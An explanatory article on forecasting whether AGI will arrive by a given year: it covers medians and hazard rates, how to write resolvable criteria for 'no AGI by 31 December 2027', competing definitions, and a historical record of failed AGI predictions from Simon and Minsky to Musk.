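# Predicting that AGI will not arrive by a given year, and what the record of failed AGI predictions shows

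## What a dated forecast about AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, so that the same system could draft a contract and design a drug trial, each about as well as a professional. Some definitions require more than this and others less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, mainly uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. Since the early decades of AI research, people have predicted the year such systems would arrive. A dated negative forecast instead gives a probability that AGI will not exist by a stated date.

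One example of a dated forecast is "no AGI by 31 December 2027", made in December 2026, about thirteen months before the deadline. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of large language models, made such a forecast at a technology summit in Dubai. He said AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a Turkish news report of December 2026.

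A flat claim that AGI won't arrive by a given year isn't a forecast, because it doesn't say how sure the speaker is. Someone who gives "no AGI by the end of 2027" a 60% chance and someone who gives it 99.9% can both truthfully say they don't expect AGI next year. But the first gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then and the second gives it 0.1%, so they ought to behave very differently. In *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay about planning when nobody knows how far off powerful AI is, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be correct to say that it probably won't erupt, but irresponsible to carry on as if it won't.

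### The median date and the chance for next year

Most people who talk about AGI give a year. A careful forecaster's year is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to exist. A median of 2035 doesn't rule out AGI in 2027, because it doesn't show how the forecaster spreads the probability across the years before and after 2035.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both give the end of 2035 as the date in their AGI forecasts. Ruth thinks AGI needs several more advances, each of which will take a few years. Omar thinks current methods may be very close to AGI, but that if they fall short, a long wait will follow. Their full forecasts might look like this (the numbers are invented).

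Ruth's forecast:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% |
| 2030 | 12% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2040 | 80% |
| 2050 | 97% |

Omar's forecast:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% |
| 2030 | 33% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2040 | 60% |
| 2050 | 73% |

These probabilities are cumulative, so each row includes the rows above it and the numbers can only rise. The chance of no AGI by 31 December 2027 is 100% minus the first row, which is 98% for Ruth and 80% for Omar. Omar thinks AGI by that date is ten times as likely as Ruth does, but someone who heard only "2035" from each of them would think they agreed.

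The tables also show how a forecast changes when a year passes without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and neither forecaster has learned anything else. Omar has to remove the 20% he had assigned to the period that has now passed. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so his new median is at the 60% mark of his old table, which is the end of 2040. His median is now five years later than it was a year ago, although he hasn't changed his mind about how AI works. Ruth's is about two months later. A forecaster who keeps postponing the date may therefore be updating correctly or may just be wrong every time, and an outsider can't tell which from the postponements alone.

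Real forecasts tend to be wide like Omar's, even among people known for naming early dates, of whom Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is probably the best known. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, which has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by some point in 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after about 2050. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad, and he put 80% of the probability between three and a hundred years away.

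A forecaster can also be confident that AGI will not arrive in the near future without having a distant median forecast. The AI company Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a datacentre full of Nobel-level minds, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave that prediction around a 6% chance of coming true. The same post gave AI at least that capable a better than even chance of arriving within ten years.

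A third kind of number, the *modal year*, has caused confusion in the press. It is the single most likely year, and it can come well before the median when a long tail of later dates is possible. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in the field, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, but by then many readers had taken the title as a deadline. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers compared the old modal year with newer medians, which made the group's forecasts seem to have moved later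 by more than they had. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

Some median forecasts are also conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel survey from the spring of 2026, asked AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median answer was 80%. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because the medians of two separate questions needn't multiply neatly. Reporting 2050 as the experts' median date is therefore fair only if the assumption is stated. Without the assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance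 of arriving is later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

### Five terms for reasoning about the chance

A forecast such as 2% or 20% usually starts from a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If the 8:10 train was late on 12 of the last 60 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 20%, and that is a sensible first guess for tomorrow. Redwood Research applied this reasoning to one route to early AGI, a sudden leap in methods. It estimated in a post that AI breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen roughly once a decade, rather than every couple of years, so a forecast that depends on one in the next twelve months starts at roughly one in ten.

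The hard part is choosing the comparable cases, which are called the *reference class*. Tomorrow's 8:10 is a train on this line, but it is also a Monday train in December, and Monday trains in December may be late half the time. Similarly, AGI by the end of 2027 belongs both to the class of AGI dates that people have announced and to the class of things that people expected AI to be unable to do for years, and these two classes have very different records.

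For an event that can happen only once, the useful quantity is often the *hazard rate*, which is the chance that it happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened so far. For example, the chance that an old refrigerator that still runs will break down this year differs from the share of all refrigerators that break down at that age, because many failed earlier. Ruth's table implies a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year from 2028 to 2030 and nearly 11% a year in the five years after that. Omar's falls from 20% for the thirteen months to the end of 2027 to just under 6% a year afterwards. Much of their disagreement is about whether the hazard rate of AGI is rising or falling.

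*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days that she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration describes many forecasts together, and no single day can show that she was miscalibrated unless she had said 0% or 100%. Redwood Research makes this allowance for Anthropic, saying that if the company meant about 50%, a miss should shift opinion only a limited amount, because good forecasters miss half the time at that probability. Calibration is even harder to judge for AGI, which will arrive at most once, so forecasters can build up a record only on other questions. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

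New evidence comes in through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a wet umbrella in the hall is nine times as probable on a rainy day as on a dry one, the ratio is nine. Doctors use the same arithmetic to read test results. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye clinicians, starts from a patient over 40 in southern India, who has about a 2.5% chance of having the commonest form of glaucoma before any examination. In odds that is 1 to 39. Suppose a test with a ratio of 10 comes back positive. The rule is

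odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

so the odds become 10 to 39, or a chance of about 20%. The test was strong and the patient still probably doesn't have glaucoma. A ratio of 1, on the other hand, leaves the odds where they were, however dramatic the evidence looks. An astonishing new AI result counts in favour of AGI by the end of 2027 only to the extent that such a result is more probable if AGI is about to arrive than if it is still ten years off.

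### Two errors with opposite lessons

AI forecasters have erred in two directions, often at the same time. One error is to expect AGI too early. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats these as the same prediction with a new date. He says he offered each time to bet Musk a million dollars against it and got no reply. As more of these dates pass without AGI, it feels more comfortable to predict that AGI won't arrive by the next one.

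The other error is to expect progress to be slower than it is. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and is more bullish than most, reports this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He had given the event a 7% chance by December 2027, the same deadline as in the example here. He was therefore 93% confident that it would not happen by then, and he already counts that forecast as badly wrong, more than a year before the deadline. By the rule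 of calibration above, one miss at 93% proves little. But Todd finds that most forecasters underestimated AI's progress on mathematics and coding tests, as well as company revenue, and that pattern is a reason to be wary of confident forecasts that AGI will not arrive by a given year.

The two records don't necessarily cancel out, because the early dates were mostly for AGI as a whole, while the slow forecasts were mostly for particular abilities that someone could test. AI can improve quickly at those abilities and still be unable to do some other part of human work. Todd himself notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Even a single group can have a mixed record. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds that the heads of AI companies have been too optimistic but were still among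 the most accurate about recent progress. AI researchers in general have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The main thing to settle before giving a probability for 2027 is how much weight each record deserves for AGI in particular.

In December 2026, published forecasts differ widely on that number. Every predicted date for AGI so far has passed without it, on anything but the loosest definition (Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best systems of the time already qualified). Meanwhile, AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a sceptic's essay, gives a best guess of perhaps less than 1 in 10,000 for AGI by the end of 2032, five years after the date in question. *Q3.5 Timelines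 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November post from the AI Futures Project with Kokotajlo among its authors, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Moving from the essay's figure to even odds would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The two sides may differ partly because they mean different things by AGI.

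## Writing the prediction so that it can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast unless people who disagree about AI would agree, once the date has passed, on whether it came true. "No AGI by 31 December 2027" doesn't meet that standard because it specifies almost nothing except the date. A judge would also need to know how well the AI must perform, how much of human work it must cover, what it may cost, whether it must do physical work, whether a secret system counts, and what to do if a government halts the research. The written answers to such questions are the forecast's *resolution criteria*.

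### The clauses of a resolvable claim

The capability threshold specifies which people AI has to match. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that randomly chosen people are a poor standard because employers hire specialists. He cites a 2023 Google DeepMind framework that uses skilled people instead. In it, AI that beats half of them is "competent AGI" and AI that beats 90% of them is "expert AGI". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes a much higher threshold that only a large group of top experts could reach together.

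A threshold also needs a success rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. A prediction about whether AI "can do" a job is therefore ambiguous by about a factor of ten in task length unless it states a success rate.

The criteria also have to specify whether "the AI" means a bare model or a model with memory and tools, because the same model can legitimately get very different scores in different set-ups. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

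The vague words in a definition of AGI are usually the ones about breadth, meaning how many tasks the AI must be able to do. AI Futures Project defines *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A reader of AI Futures Project objected that this is like predicting when spaceships will go "almost" at the speed of light, where 99% is far harder than 98%. Giving a percentage helps only if the prediction makes clear what it is a percentage of. AI that can do 90% of the tasks in every job may be unable to hold any of those jobs, because somebody still has to do the other 10%, whereas AI that can do 90% of jobs from start to finish could replace the people in them.

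Whether a prediction comes true can depend entirely on how its definition of AGI treats cost or physical work. An AI lawyer that beats every human lawyer but costs $10,000 an hour counts as AGI under a definition with no price limit, but not under one that compares its price with a human's. A definition that covers all human work includes plumbing and nursing, so meeting it requires robots that can do those jobs.

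It also matters whether the AI must be on sale. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to AGI Society, the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which the company had just released. A forecaster who counts only commercial products would have to ignore that internal model.

"By 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. A prediction also needs separate dates for the event and the verdict, because a company might finish AGI in December and reveal it in March.

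The hardest choice may be who judges whether AGI has arrived. Large sums depended on that judgment for OpenAI and Microsoft, because their contract tied some of Microsoft's rights and revenue to the arrival of AGI. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) recounts how the two companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for the licence.

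Finally, the forecaster has to decide whether the prediction accounts for the possibility that someone deliberately slows AI development. Since its update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It made this change because its written materials had implied that its forecasts accounted for slowdowns, but some of its members' forecasts didn't. Its probabilities for AGI therefore leave out the chance that a government slows development. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance at full speed and sees a 10% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past the deadline, the unconditional chance of AGI is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, and the chance of no AGI rises from 50% to 55%.

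### Seven wordings side by side

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions, which both replace the word with a set of tests. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria of the easier one. A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize;
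- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in under 100 hours of play.

The harder question has four tests: a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, a broad set of academic questions, a set of coding-interview problems, and the robotic assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car or something equivalent. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that copies these criteria, can be settled by a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts whom the author picks.

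Surveys mostly describe a level of ability instead. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for AI Impacts, whose surveys define *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel, LEAP, a more detailed definition. It compares AI with how well professionals worked in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people start working with better AI. But the standard is still unclear, because the main text of the post compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote compares it with "the top human performance".

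Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a shorter definition in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as "AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), an annual list that its compilers grade a year later, has an even shorter entry that reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

| Wording | What AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit | Who decides |
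|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass four tests of conversation, common sense, school maths and one video game | No | None | Demonstration, developers' statement, or the author and two experts |
| Metaculus, "general" | Pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and coding, and build a model car | Yes | None | Demonstration, developers' statement, or the author and two experts |
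| HLMI | Do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than workers | Nobody named |
| LEAP, 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, as a commercial product | No | Five times human cost | Majority of the panel |
| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None | Nobody named |
| Alexander | Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | None | Nobody named |
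| State of AI Report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The report's compilers |

AI could plausibly meet the "weakly general" criteria by the end of 2027, and Metaculus forecasters gave a median of September 2027 in a 2026 listing. Some of the remaining obstacles concern how the test is run. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web, and someone has to test the system on the Atari game. The "general" question is harder because it requires assembling a model car, although one successful demonstration would be enough. Its median was about three years later. Even if a system met those criteria, many people might not call it AGI. A small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would find it absurd to call the passing system AGI.

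Alexander's version could also be met by 2027, and he gives that a 25% chance. But it is hard to settle. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader wrote that Anthropic's model Fable already met the standard, and another replied that it obviously didn't. Others asked whether he was counting individual jobs or types of job. Several thought he was predicting mass unemployment, although he distinguishes what AI can do from what employers use it for. He gives even odds that at least ten years would pass between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

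HLMI is the least likely to arrive by the end of 2027, because a single trade in which people are still better or cheaper rules it out. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work but still requires a product that anyone can buy to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation.

If everything that meets definition A also meets definition B, then A can't be more likely than B to be met by a given date. TED-AI, which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would easily clear LEAP's capability threshold. Yet in early 2026 Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, while that spring LEAP's experts gave their lower threshold only about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's conditions on price and sale might explain a delay of a year or two, but hardly a decade. Most of the gap is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which better definitions won't resolve.

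The forecast "AGI 2027." is too vague for anyone to say whether it is plausible. Most of the other forecasts on the list are much more specific, such as the one that an AI agent will fail half as often at unfamiliar tasks after working for customers for a month, while still running on the same model. The State of AI Report had a similar difficulty grading a 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion. It gave the forecast a "partial" and wrote, "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

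### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

The most thorough attempt to make someone else's AGI forecast precise enough to settle is a November 2025 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt. It examines Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic made the prediction in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House science office, and described AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. An earlier essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives more detail. The AI would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks that take weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

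That is a vivid description, but it doesn't contain a test. The probability is also unclear. Anthropic's blog post said "we expect" powerful AI by then, while the document it actually submitted said that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Amodei's essay had said that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% as a working assumption. He then turned the description into three things that powerful AI should be able to automate:

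- practically all AI research and development, with AI progress going at least as fast as it would with human researchers;
- practically all the remote scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The last two don't require AI to take over everywhere at once, since there might not be enough computing power for that. Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. He reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year and adds two months to be charitable. The result would be less clear if AI could do one of the three but not the others. Greenblatt partly resolves this by treating AI research as the minimum that Anthropic must have meant. AI research is also the easiest of the three to check, at least for people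 who work at AI companies. The prediction doesn't require a public release, so outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best system to itself.

Anyone who believed the prediction would need to prepare well before July 2027, so waiting until then would be a poor way to test it. Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from a system that finishes training at the start of March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, which reaches a similar level of AI in September 2027, into about 60% of the time.

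| Date | What should be true inside the AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day, and engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks, and engineers work almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months, and engineers work about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering |
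| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Greenblatt, who gave the prediction about a 6% chance, expected December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row. He also wrote in advance that he would raise his estimate to perhaps 15% if the June milestones came true. The increase is modest because several hard steps would still remain.

The milestones are hard to check, as Greenblatt acknowledges, because nobody outside a company can easily measure how much faster its engineers work. They are also his reconstruction of Anthropic's view, and Anthropic never adopted them. If AI misses one, Anthropic can fairly reply that it expected a different path, though that reply would be more convincing if Anthropic had published its own milestones.

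### Moving the bar

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came into use because the meaning of "artificial intelligence" had changed. By about 2000, according to Huxiu, people were using the older term for chess programs and spam filters. A group of researchers who still wanted to build machines with general abilities needed a title for a book, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". They later learned that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997.

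The meaning of the new term has drifted too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society, which compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra had scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a spiritual concept. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration would have needed the expert panel's confirmation. Huang had a commercial interest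 too, and his post went on to mention 400,000 more chips about to come online, according to Huxiu.

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a more careful case that AGI is already here. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, they assume that individual people, from children to Einstein, have general intelligence even though no one is good at everything. They therefore argue that a fair test is whether AI has the core mental abilities at a level comparable to a person's, and conclude that current language models do. They accept that the models don't form goals of their own, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They also accuse sceptics of always predicting failure "just beyond current achievements".

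In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this conclusion depends on weakening the term. They say AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, which high scores on known tests don't establish. Todd took a simpler approach and checked AI against the most prominent definitions in early 2026. He found that it was superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". If AI had met that definition, employers would have preferred it to a person for almost any job, and they clearly didn't. Some of the gaps Todd listed may have narrowed since, but his method still works because he chose definitions that other people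 had written down before he looked at the evidence.

Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence is reasonable, but it's useless for a forecast about 2027, because under it "no AGI by 31 December 2027" was already false in February 2026. Most people who ask about AGI want to know when AI could do nearly all the work that people do, and a system can meet Chen and colleagues' looser definition without being able to do that.

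Sceptics also change the standard for AGI. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, such as when machines won at chess and Go. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, complains to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far better than people do from far less reading. That may be a sound view of intelligence, but it would rule out a system that had to read the entire internet, even if the system could then do every office job in the world.

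Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system has the core parts of general intelligence. Taken strictly, this would mean that no AI could meet their standard through its behaviour, and that testing what AI does could never settle an AGI forecast. But their essay also lists testable failures, including poor reliability in unfamiliar situations and trouble with long tasks.

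Marcus has also set a test in advance, which sceptics rarely do. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten difficult tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted at most four successes, and possibly none, before writing, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Anyone can check that prediction against the list at the end of 2027.

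### The example in full

A complete version of the prediction "no AGI by 31 December 2027" might read as follows. It uses LEAP's threshold but also counts systems that aren't for sale.

> At the end of 31 December 2027, no AI system, released or unreleased, will be able to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To count as able to do a task, a system must do it better than a professional who outperformed 90% of colleagues in 2025, succeed at least as reliably, and cost at most five times as much. It may use memory, software tools and other AI, but no more human help than the professional would get. Five judges, whom the forecaster and an opponent choose together in advance, will decide by majority on 31 December 2028, using all the evidence available by then. The forecast counts as correct if they can't tell, or if a war, a chip shortage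 or a deliberate slowdown prevented AGI.

Suppose that a company finishes a new system in November 2027. It does 93% of the tasks in every office occupation at the required level, for four times what a person would cost, although top experts still beat it at many of them. The company keeps it secret until March 2028 and then puts it on sale. As written, the forecast is wrong. Any one of these changes would make it right:

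| Change to the wording | Why the forecast becomes correct |
|---|---|
| AI must cost no more than a human worker | The system costs four times as much |
| AI must be on sale by the deadline | Sales start in March 2028 |
| AI must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Experts still beat it at many of them |
| AI must also do physical work | The system has no body |
| The judges decide on 31 January 2028 | The system is still secret |

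A correct forecast can just as easily be judged wrong. Suppose instead that AI is still well short of the threshold at the end of 2027. If the clause about the judges let a developer's statement settle the forecast, an announcement like Brockman's might be enough for it to be judged wrong. If governments had stopped the training of larger models in June 2027, the forecast as written would be correct. Under AI Futures Project's condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, it would be void, meaning neither right nor wrong.

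## Predictions that AGI would arrive by a given year

Hardly any of the famous predictions of AGI came with criteria as precise as these. But most of them described a machine so capable that we can tell without a panel of judges that it didn't arrive on time. It is harder to establish what the predictors actually wrote and whether other researchers agreed with them.

### What the predictors wrote

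Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many early predictions and read them in context. He found that some of the first AI researchers were far too optimistic, but that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list of failed and pending forecasts, dates the sentence to 1965. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like AGI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. That reading seems too generous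 to Simon, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job, and Simon explicitly distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave four different dates in eleven years. In 1959, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 1972 to 1989. In 1962, he guessed 1978 for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and take over the work of science. In 1965, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970, his date was 1994, give or take ten years. Good did state his uncertainty, and "more probable than not" could mean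 a probability as low as 55%.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967, he went further and wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The full sentence is even more confident than the Archive's version, which leaves out the words "I am convinced" and Minsky's explanation that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

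The most extreme quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that his estimate at the time was four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him giving that range is from 1981, so it may not be what he thought in 1970. Even so, the *Life* quotation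 should not be counted as Minsky's prediction, because he disowned it immediately.

The table lists the best-known predictions whose dates have passed. For the entries from 1988 to 2005, the wording is the Archive's.

| Made | Predictor | Wording | Due | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | 20 | Failed |
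| 1962 | I. J. Good | Intelligence explosion: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | 16 | Failed |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | "More probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" comes "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | 35 | Failed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation, the problem of AI "will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | About 30 | Failed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | 3 to 8 | Minsky denied saying it |
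| 1970 | I. J. Good | Ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 | 14 to 34 | Failed |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | "Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 2010 | 22 | Failed |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, novelist and mathematician | "The technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | 30 | Failed |
| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Self-improving AI takes off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2020 | 4 to 19 | Failed |
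| 2005 | Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Intelligent machines: "I would be surprised if it took more than fifteen years" | 2020 | 15 | Failed |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Under 2 | Failed |

Vinge's entry is the most open to dispute, because he predicted only that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. If AGI arrives soon and turns out to run on the chips of 2023, his defenders could reasonably argue that people had the means by then. Musk is the only person on the list who certainly named a date less than five years away. Most of the others named dates 15 to 35 years ahead.

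### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

A few quotations can't show how people usually predict AGI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for AI with human-level abilities. The rest included arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies.

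Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using these rules:

- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the prediction was a survey, he took the median respondent's answer.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it unchanged as the date for human-level AI.

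The rules left a lot to Armstrong's judgement. If someone wrote in 2000 that AGI would arrive "during this century", he could record the date as 2100, the deadline, or 2050, the midpoint of the range. Counting a survey as one prediction also gives dozens of computer scientists the same weight as one journalist.

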